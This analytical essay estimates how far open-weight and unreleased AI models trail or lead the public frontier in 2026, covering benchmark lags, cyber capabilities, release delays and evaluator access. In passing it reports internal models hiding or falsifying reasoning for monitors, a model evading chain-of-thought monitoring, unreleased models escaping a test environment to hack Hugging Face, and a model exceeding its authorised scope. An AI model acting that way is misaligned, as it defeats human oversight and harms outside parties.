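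When Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. Converting from points gives a figure 0.4 to 0.9 months higher, depending on the rate, and rounding and the uneven timing of releases could account for the difference. Six months is the better estimate of how far behind a rival is, while four is more useful for judging how soon it might plausibly have caught up. The 5% rule also favours models with few test results, because a very uncertain score is more likely to beat a higher one by chance.

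The accuracy of a conversion from points to months depends on the rate of progress it assumes. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from the first to the second. The forward lag depends on how quickly the reference group improves. If the best open score rose by 12 points a year, open models would need eight months to gain 8 points, even though the backward lag was 6.4 months. If AI research accelerates, the same lag in months will correspond to a larger gap in points.

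Published scores also change, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results arrive. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 156.6 points in the May 2026 data and 154.6 in a later edition, a drop equal to more than six weeks of progress at the frontier. The scores being compared should therefore come from the same edition.

### Different leads in different domains

A single index hides large differences in lag between kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture. Cybersecurity has received more attention because a short lag there leaves defenders little time to fix their software before attackers get similar tools.

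In July 2026 UK AISI estimated publicly for the first time how far open-weight models lag the frontier in cyber capabilities, putting the gap at four to seven months. The range comes from two kinds of test. On narrow tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack in a long series of steps, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November. An open model can evidently be closer to the frontier on isolated skills than on a complete attack. UK AISI had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the open models were also much cheaper to run, which matters to an attacker who wants to run many copies.

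The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and reported a capability gap, judging it probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release but "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". The two governments' findings are compatible, because a model only a few months behind can be far weaker after a large jump in capability. UK AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

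Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, prompted disagreement about how long Mythos Preview's lead had lasted. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in April to give defenders a head start of unknown length. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in an Anthropic post, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models with similar capabilities had arrived. Like Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 could build complete cyber exploits on its own, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. GLM-5.3 was already in use by 21 August, when Cloutier and colleagues discussed it, so on Anthropic's account the head start lasted at most about four and a half months from Mythos Preview's announcement.

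Epoch AI's estimate suggests a longer lead. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimated that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier on a version of the ECI for cyber capabilities. If he counted back from its release, GLM-5.3 had at best reached the level of about February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Both findings could be right, since two models can share an important ability but differ in how often they succeed. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to emphasise the danger, because it competes with Z.ai and advertises its own safeguards.

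For some purposes, a model six months behind is already good enough. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who can do that has little need for the best closed model, at least against Firefox users.

### Different reference groups

The measured lead can depend as much on which groups are compared as on which test is used. Since 2023 every model at the frontier of the ECI has come from the United States, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Open models had a shorter lag, partly because some of the best early ones, such as Meta's Llama models, were American. Since mid-2024, restricting the comparison to Chinese open models has made little difference. The best open models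 that fit on a consumer graphics card are further behind the frontier, by up to a year according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

A rival laboratory is usually much closer than any of these groups. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, the longest of any model, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). As of June 2026, the lead had changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4 in February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, and the second-longest, o1's, lasted a little over three months.

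Those periods are for single models, and companies have stayed in front for longer. By Epoch AI's scores, eight of the 17 changes replaced one OpenAI model with another. OpenAI led continuously for about seven months, from 16 April to 18 November 2025. Google then led for three weeks. OpenAI regained the lead on 11 December and held it for about six months, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026.

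Many of these leads were also very small. Claude Fable 5 took first place with 162.5 points against 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro, and their 90% intervals overlap almost completely. At 14 points a year, the difference equals about three weeks of progress. These figures also compare only released models, and either company may have been using a better one privately. A developer can therefore be well ahead of the public while a rival laboratory has an equal or better model.

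The lead Anthropic's staff had with Mythos Preview varies greatly depending on whom they are compared with and at what. They first got an early version on 24 February 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* converts Anthropic's internal scores into an ECI estimate of 161, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 Pro on sale on 23 April, and it had 159.4 points in Epoch AI's data the following month. If the early version was already as good as the later one, and if a statistical tie counts as catching up, Anthropic's staff were ahead of the public in general capability for 58 days. Their lead over OpenAI's staff was probably shorter, and may not have existed, because OpenAI had GPT-5.5 Pro before its customers did.

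Mythos Preview looked much further ahead of Chinese developers. The article's trend line has them reaching 161 points in March 2027, eleven months after the model was announced and more than twelve after staff first got access. This probably overestimates the lead, because the forecast used a preliminary score for Kimi K3 that Epoch AI later raised by almost two points. Fasano and colleagues judged that the lead over users of open-weight models in building exploits had ended by September.

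A lead also depends on which version of a model each group can use. When the public got Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, with its cybersecurity safeguards on, people could match Mythos Preview in most kinds of work but not in hacking. Saying that Anthropic was two or twelve months ahead is therefore meaningless without specifying who had the model, who they were ahead of, in what domain, and which version each side could use.

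## How long developers have used models before releasing them

Developers announce when they release a model but rarely publish the date when their staff first used it. Outsiders therefore usually have to measure the release delay from some other event, and the choice of event can change the result from days to months. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, received OpenAI's o1-preview on 3 September 2024, nine days before its release. Buck and Anders put the delay at ten months for the same model in *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the safety organisation Redwood Research.

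Counting from the end of pretraining overstates the delay, because the network isn't yet a useful assistant at that point. The time since an announcement or the first outside test is only a minimum, since the developer already had some version of the model by then, perhaps for a long time.

Most of the known dates come from system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) quotes what several of them disclose about internal use. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (miclchen) lists when outside testers got access. miclchen compiled the list with Claude Opus 4.6 and checked only some entries, so dates taken from it may be wrong. Release dates are for the first countries to get each model.

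| Model | Start of the clock | Public release | Delay | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months | Fairly good; 6 months if counted from internal availability |
| o1-preview | Q* research project, November 2023 | 12 September 2024 | 10 months | Weak; Q* may not have been a usable model |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training, early 2024 | June or October 2024 | 2 to 9 months | Weak; inferred from one remark |
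| GPT-4o | First outside test, early March 2024 | 13 May 2024 | At least 2.5 months | Fairly good; miclchen, from OpenAI's system card |
| o3 | Announcement, 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | At least 3.9 months | Good dates, but the released version may differ |
| GPT-5 | First outside test, 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | At least 4 weeks | Fairly good; miclchen, from METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | First outside test, 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | At least 12 days | Fairly good; miclchen, from Anthropic's system card |
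| GPT-5.5 | First outside test, 2 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | At least 3 weeks | Fairly good; release date is that of GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal use, date unpublished | Spring 2026 | Unknown | Anthropic confirms substantial internal use |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First wide internal use, 24 February 2026 | None | None to calculate | Very good; Anthropic gives the date |
| Claude Fable 5 | Internal use, date unpublished | 9 June 2026 | Unknown | Only the release date is known |
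| GPT-6 Astra | Announcement, 7 August 2026 | From 3 September 2026 | At least 27 days | Good dates; OpenAI mentions "weeks" of internal use |

### From GPT-4 to o3

The two figures for GPT-4 are compatible, because OpenAI would have needed some time after pretraining to turn the network into an assistant. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022. ChatGPT came out that November with an older model, so OpenAI's staff already had a better model than the public did.

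The ten-month figure for o1 is counted from Q*, an OpenAI research project that existed by November 2023 and that Buck and Anders treat as an early form of o1. A promising research project can be far from being a model that staff can use for their own work. OpenAI's researchers may have had a ten-month lead in knowledge, but other employees probably had a working model for less time, though it could be anywhere from nine days to ten months.

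The only clue for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in January 2025 that the company had trained it nine to 12 months earlier. Anthropic had released two models under that name, one about seven months before he wrote and the other about three. The delay between training and release was therefore two to five months if he meant the older model, or six to nine if he meant the newer one. He also didn't specify whether "training" meant pretraining alone. If it did, staff would have started using the model later and had it for less time before release.

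### The models of 2026

Anthropic gave staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 late in training, and more people used them over time, so internal use had no single start date. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7 mentions substantial internal use but gives no date, and OpenAI mentions internal use of a "pre-final version" of GPT-5.5. Pistillo cites the companies' statements about all three models as evidence that they were used privately before release, but none shows for how long.

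Mythos Preview has the best-documented timeline of any recent model:

- 5 February 2026: Anthropic releases Opus 4.6, its best public model at the time.
- 24 February: after a 24-hour alignment review, staff get an early version of Mythos Preview.
- 7 April: Anthropic announces the model and limits outside access to selected partners, 42 days after staff first got it.
- 23 April: OpenAI puts GPT-5.5 Pro on sale, which is roughly level with Mythos Preview in general capability.
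- 9 June: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public, 105 days after staff first got Mythos Preview.
- 12 June: Anthropic suspends Fable 5 after a US export-control order.

Anthropic's staff got a much better model only 19 days after the company released Opus 4.6. A developer that trains new models continuously can be ahead of its customers nearly all the time, even if it releases each model after only a short delay.

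The 105 days measure how long the public waited for Anthropic to sell a model in the same class as Mythos Preview. They don't measure the delay in releasing a single model, because Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of a new model. Fable 5's own delay was probably much shorter, because on 7 April, nine weeks before its launch, Anthropic wrote that it was still developing its next generation of general-access models. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reports that by June, access to Mythos Preview had also grown from a small group of partners to several hundred organisations, which is more than the roughly 150 that TechSpot reported.

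The start date for GPT-6 Astra is less clear. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, describes internal evaluations from the previous few days. The first customers got the model 27 days later. OpenAI must have had a version before August, because it paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says it rolled the model out internally "weeks before launch". That could refer to the wide rollout to staff, which followed a period of restricted use, so some researchers may have had Astra for considerably longer.

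### How long outside evaluators had access

Outside evaluators usually get a model near the end of its private period. The periods that miclchen found for recent models mostly run from a few days to three weeks:

| Model | Evaluator | Documented access or testing time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier version |
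| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days by OpenAI's account, three weeks by METR's |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2 to 3 days of attacks on the model |
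| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | 8 days |

Developers don't always disclose how long testers had, so these cases may not be typical. Some testers of earlier models had much longer. OpenAI gave its testers successive versions of GPT-4o from early March 2024 until late June, more than a month after launch. Google's testers had Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks".

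The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations. GPT-5 came closest to that among the later models in the table. METR received a first version of the model four weeks before launch and spent three weeks on the evaluation.

Evaluators with too little time can miss what a model can do or reach no conclusion. Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

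Time also limited an outside test of Mythos Preview's ability to do AI research. The testers gave the model an unpublished machine-learning task to see whether it would rediscover five insights that its human authors considered important. It found four, compared with two for Opus 4.6. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find and implement the insights, according to an estimate based on a simplified version of the task. Each experiment took a long time, so Mythos Preview could run only a limited number. Anthropic attributes the missed insight partly to this limit and partly to the model's poor judgement of its own ideas, and treats the result as a lower bound.

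### Has competition shortened the delays?

Buck and Anders argue that long private periods have become rare. They say companies now release models fairly soon after training and testing them, largely because of competition, which would probably keep OpenAI from holding back a leading model for seven months again. Their undated post was online by 11 May 2026 and cites the Mythos Preview results that Anthropic published on 7 April, so it describes the market before Fable 5 and Astra launched.

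OpenAI's record is the best evidence for their view. It had GPT-4 internally for six months and says it had Astra for "weeks", though that could mean three weeks or ten.

The rest of the table supports them less than it seems to, because much of the fall in delays, from many months to a few weeks, comes from the change in starting point. Counted from the first outside test, o1-preview's delay was nine days in 2024, shorter than GPT-5's 28 days in 2025 or GPT-5.5's 21 days in 2026. Anthropic's delays on the same basis were seven days for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 11 for Opus 4.5 and 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-4o's delay was much longer, at about two and a half months, but there is no clear decline among the models after it.

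If delays have become shorter, the reason may be smaller upgrades as well as competition. Developers now release models every few weeks or months, and a modest improvement on a familiar model may need less checking than GPT-4 did.

Mythos Preview is the clearest counterexample. OpenAI began selling a model of similar general capability 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, and Anthropic still waited another 47 days before it sold one of its own. Competition gave the public a similar model sooner, but from a rival. Buck and Anders acknowledge the case in a footnote, noting that Anthropic published test results about a month after internal deployment (six weeks by Anthropic's dates). Outsiders therefore knew roughly what Mythos Preview could do but couldn't use it.

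Buck and Anders guess that working inside a frontier AI company is as useful to a safety researcher as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and the company staff they asked gave a similar median answer. That figure mainly reflects access to information, including training methods and how companies handle safety, so it is not an estimate of how long employees have a better model. One commenter replied that the information lead can be much longer, because people inside a laboratory work on ideas years before anyone knows the ideas will succeed.

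They also expect the pressure to release to weaken if one company pulls far ahead, for instance because its models speed up its own research. The company could then sell weaker products and keep its best models for internal work. Anthropic also withheld Mythos Preview from the public, but gave a different reason.

Competition probably keeps delays short for ordinary models, though the evidence on dates is too poor to prove it. It has had less effect on delays for models that their developers consider dangerous. In 2026 these included Mythos Preview and Astra, the most capable models their companies had built.

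### Causes of delay

Testing alone doesn't explain a delay of several months. Anthropic's internal alignment review of Mythos Preview took a day, and most outside evaluators had three weeks or less. Building safeguards in response to the results can take longer. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested protections. On 1 September, it announced that it considered the safeguards sufficient for release. The safety work probably added less than those 25 days, because OpenAI would have needed some of that time to prepare the launch anyway.

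Anthropic faced a similar task after Mythos Preview. Its partners were vetted, so its classifiers detected misuse without blocking requests. A general release would need safeguards that blocked clearly harmful requests and many requests with both defensive and offensive uses. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi compares the decision not to release the model generally to OpenAI's initial refusal to release GPT-2, an early language model that turned out to be harmless. OpenAI held GPT-2 back because it didn't know what the effects would be, whereas Anthropic had specific evidence of danger from the flaws Mythos Preview had found.

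Security work can delay a developer's own staff as well as the public. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters until it had built safer arrangements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 18 August, many training and evaluation jobs for Astra were still on hold. Such a pause delays release without giving staff an equal amount of extra private use, whereas staff get the full benefit when a company withholds a finished model only from the public.

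Product work is harder to measure because it overlaps with training. Staff may start using an early snapshot that makes too many mistakes to sell, while the developer keeps improving it. OpenAI released o3 almost four months after announcing it, but the dates do not show how much of that time went into improving the model and how much into turning it into a product. Astra's weeks of private use contributed to both product development and the safeguards for customers.

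Serving cost has mostly affected the last stage of a release, as with the usage credits for Fable 5 and the limited first group for Astra. There is little sign that it has kept a finished model private for months. Safeguards add to the shortage of computing capacity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its internal training and evaluations takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A company can also limit demand through price. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI charged the same for Astra as Anthropic did for Fable 5, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

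Fear that others will copy a model by distillation gives developers a clear motive to delay its release, and Buck and Anders think distillation probably contributed substantially to today's open-weight models. But Anthropic and OpenAI both cited cyber capabilities when they explained their decisions on Mythos Preview and Astra, and Anthropic released Fable 5 despite the risk of copying. Fable 5 has classifiers for distillation requests, and so far there is clearer evidence that the risk has led developers to restrict public models than that it has delayed their release.

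Governments can also delay a launch, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, or interrupt access afterward. The public waited 105 days for Fable 5 and then had it for three days before the export-control order cut it off.

### Missing models

Nobody can calculate a model's release delay until the model is released, so recent delays look shorter than they are. Suppose a developer starts using two new models every month, and releases one after a month and the other after nine. The average delay is five months. An outsider who looks at models started between one and eight months ago will find only the quick releases and calculate an average of one month. Older models will still average five months, so the delay will seem to have fallen from five months to one even though the developer has changed nothing.

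Statisticians deal with this by keeping unfinished cases in the data as minimum values. Outsiders can count Mythos Preview this way because Anthropic published the date its staff first got the model. By 30 September 2026, 218 days had passed since then, about as long as the public waited for GPT-4 after pretraining. But outsiders can't do the same for a model they have never heard of or whose start date is secret.

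The older examples may instead be biased toward long delays. People remember GPT-4 and o1 partly because OpenAI kept them private for so long, while hardly anyone has recorded how quickly less notable models of the same period came out. Together, the missing long delays in recent data and the missing short ones in older data would make delays appear to shrink even if the typical delay had stayed the same.

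## Models that stay inside: what is known about the unreleased frontier

Outsiders usually have no test scores for a withheld model, so they have to judge it mainly by what it has produced, most of it mathematics. On 24 November 2026, Mills reported for Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models "far more powerful" than the ones they sell. Her sources were more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. She gives no benchmark results for these models and no dates for when staff first used them.

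### What insiders told Axios

According to Mills's sources, recent advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research shocked the companies' researchers. The sources said the models are hard or impossible to contain in internal tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for their human monitors. Mills adds that no internal model is yet far better than people in virtually every field.

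Some insiders think researchers can solve the control problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal is for the companies to keep their strongest models internal and sell products built on them for business, science and mathematics. According to Business Today, researchers have warned that internal testing and use also carry risks.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back, even at a cost, and had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. In Mills's account, neither spokesperson said how far ahead the unreleased models are.

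With so many sources, the gap is probably real, but "far more powerful" is too vague to show its size. An engineer might well use the phrase for a model that could complete tasks twice as long. By a rough conversion, that is a gain of five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), or only about four months of progress at the recent rate. Also, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra a week before the article, so anyone who spoke to Mills before then may have been comparing against the weaker GPT-6 Astra.

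Published evidence supports the sources' account of hidden reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. If the trend continues, an unreleased successor would be even harder to monitor.

In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face's systems. The attack shows that an unreleased model can do damage outside the company that built it. It doesn't show how far ahead of public models these models were, because a public model might have managed the same attack.

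### Mathematics from an unreleased OpenAI model

The most detailed evidence about a single withheld model comes from OpenAI. According to N+'s *¿En Qué Consiste el Problema del Milenio 'Navier Stokes'?*, the company had been training the model since 28 August 2026. On 1 September its staff heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. They set the model to work on all the problems that were still open.

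A week later OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids can break down. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Claims Solution To "Millennium Prize Math Problem" In Just 88 Hours* (2026) quotes the company crediting a model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", which customers had first been able to use five days before the announcement.

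The Navier–Stokes result is poor evidence of how much more capable the new model was. OpenAI ran as many as 10,000 agents for 88 hours, while its researchers carried ideas between groups of them. The agents wrote about 130 billion output tokens, which would cost $6.5 million at Astra's public price. Earlier in the summer, before its release, Astra had solved ten open problems with tokens worth about $2,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra*. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said at the time that Astra had not solved a Millennium Prize Problem, but the company had not spent much on each attempt. With thousands of times as much computing power, Astra might have solved Navier–Stokes too.

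Two mathematicians may also have been close to a solution. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been using OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude on the problem. Buckmaster said OpenAI's answer used the same approach as theirs, and OpenAI denies having seen their work. If they were close, experts could solve the problem without OpenAI's new model. But Alpöge may have had access to an unreleased Claude, so their progress doesn't show what public models could do.

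On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Computing power explains these results less well, because the average one took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro, which the public can buy. OpenAI also told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The company withheld the prompts and the computing time for each problem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results.

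A bigger difficulty is that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published only the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each family answered one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of them. A public model that succeeded a third as often would still have produced more than 120 families, and the release would have looked nearly as impressive. Outsiders need the public model's success rate on the same problems to estimate the gap.

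Some of the results may also be wrong. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, and revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A Lean check doesn't show whether a result is new or important.

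Public models can also do original mathematics. Days before OpenAI's release, Meta said that its Muse Spark model had helped mathematicians write six papers that solved five open problems. The mathematicians used an ordinary chat window, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). OpenAI's list is far longer and its model apparently needed much less help, so the unreleased model is probably a good deal better at mathematics. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it is two months ahead or ten.

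In earlier cases, the public did not wait long after such an announcement. OpenAI published Astra's ten results on 1 August 2026 and gave the first customers access 33 days later. In July 2025, it announced a model that had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that the company did not plan to release that model or a similar one for some months, though one researcher thought a release was possible by the end of the year.

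The Navier–Stokes model has remained unreleased for longer than Astra did after its ten results. OpenAI was working on a release when it published the manuscripts but gave no date, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Mills still described the model as unreleased on 24 November, 11 weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement.

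### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Mills reports that Alpöge used an unreleased research version of Claude. Alpöge's note did not name the version, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

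Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code, in about 175,000 files. Sutherland said that he had run the check on his own computer and had seen at least three successful checks by other professional mathematicians (Eisenstadt and Metz, *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, 21 November). The check confirms that each step follows from the previous ones, but experts must also confirm that the theorem in the code is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof contains no hidden assumptions. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years before it considers a prize. The proof had passed several computer checks within days, but full expert review had barely begun.

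If the proof is correct, Claude contributed to a result that specialists did not expect soon. Brian Conrey, a leading expert on the hypothesis, told AFP that he didn't think any human was about to find such a proof, though he had seen only Alpöge's note (Gulf News, *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*). Anthropic seems to have been surprised too. In August, after an unreleased Claude had improved a related result, the company said it did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof.

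Alpöge's expertise makes it hard to judge the model from this result. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) quotes his account of the work, which ran from 6 October to 16 November. He is a number theorist who had planned to work on the problem since he was a student, and he steered Claude towards the right setting. Claude then supplied the step he thinks will most astonish mathematicians, and he says it far outpaced him near the end. Someone with less training might have got nothing from the same model, and Alpöge might have got a long way with a public one.

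The companies also have a commercial interest in publicising such successes. The announcement came the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, although Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and said the cynical explanation was false.

### A cancelled release, and what researchers expected

OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The cancellation shows that OpenAI was willing to give up a launch, but it is weak evidence of how far the company's internal models are ahead of its public ones, because a model can fail such a test without being much more capable than its predecessor.

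The cancellation did not keep the public waiting long. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November, seven weeks after the news about GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. If GPT-6.1 Astra's capability fell between the two, as its number suggests, the public missed a modest upgrade for less than two months.

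AI researchers had expected developers to keep models internal mainly for commercial reasons. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including 11 current or former employees of frontier AI companies. Twenty gave a clear view on what would happen to models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Half of these 20 expected companies to keep the models internal, 20% expected public release, and the rest gave mixed answers, such as that it would depend on the company.

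The most common reason for keeping a model internal, mentioned in 12 interviews, was to avoid helping competitors. Ten interviews mentioned limited computing power, since chips that are serving customers can't run research at the same time. One participant guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. Six interviews mentioned security, including the risk of distillation.

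In ten interviews, however, participants mentioned financial pressure to release models. A startup founder argued that laboratories need to raise another $20 billion every year and must show investors growing revenue. Participants in seven interviews mentioned government intervention, and one thought the FBI would raid a company that kept such a model to itself.

These proportions are a rough guide to opinion in the field, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom only 25 agreed to take part, and found some of those 25 through contacts and recommendations. The interviews also took place before any 2026 models came out. Since then, OpenAI has begun selling a model that it rates as High for AI self-improvement, one of the risk categories it tracks, so a model's usefulness for AI research has not been enough to keep it internal. The record better fits the more complicated prediction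 of one participant, who expected companies to keep their largest base models internal and sell cheaper models distilled from them.

### What OpenAI disclosed about pretraining

OpenAI has published one number that applies to both released and unreleased models. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Before each token $x_i$, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Over $N$ tokens, its log-perplexity is

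$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1}).$$

A lower loss $L$ is better. With natural logarithms, $e^{-L}$ is the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to the actual next token. OpenAI calculates its figures on internal code that it keeps out of training.

Microsoft then tested MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's data, with OpenAI's permission. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, as saying the result was roughly comparable to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The last column below converts each score into the typical probability.

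| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began producing major mathematical results | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

Pachocki writes that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and that groundbreaking results began after it upgraded to the model at 0.76. His account is better evidence of a real jump than the manuscripts alone, because OpenAI had already tried earlier models on such problems. But he gives no success rates for the earlier models.

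OpenAI's chart also includes an unreleased model. thezvi reads the chart as showing a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to the next internal model. That confirms OpenAI has a better pretrained model than the one it sells, at least on this measure.

Converting the difference into months is much harder. thezvi considers GPT-5.2 only slightly better than GPT-4. If it therefore scored about 0.91 when it came out in December 2025, and if the model at 0.76 is the one OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes in September 2026, log-perplexity fell by 0.15 in nine months. At that rate, the difference of about 0.06 between GPT-5.6 Sol and the mathematics model represents three to four months of progress, but at the slower average rate between the first ChatGPT and GPT-5.2, it would represent more than two years.

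The slow rate is misleading because perplexity measures only pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning made models much more capable between 2023 and 2025 without lowering their perplexity. An internal model with better post-training could therefore be far ahead of the public one and have the same perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest achievable perplexity, and he expects small improvements to matter more as models approach it.

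thezvi also relays a concern from the philosopher Toby Ord that the shape of OpenAI's curve may come from how the company measured it. OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of held-out data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a further objection from Google DeepMind researchers, that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

Perplexity can be compared between companies only in special cases. Microsoft could compare its models with OpenAI's because it had OpenAI's data and used the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Anthropic had published no perplexity figures when thezvi wrote. He suggests securities law may be the reason, since the company was in a quiet period until 14 December after selling shares to the public.

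### Telling weeks from a year

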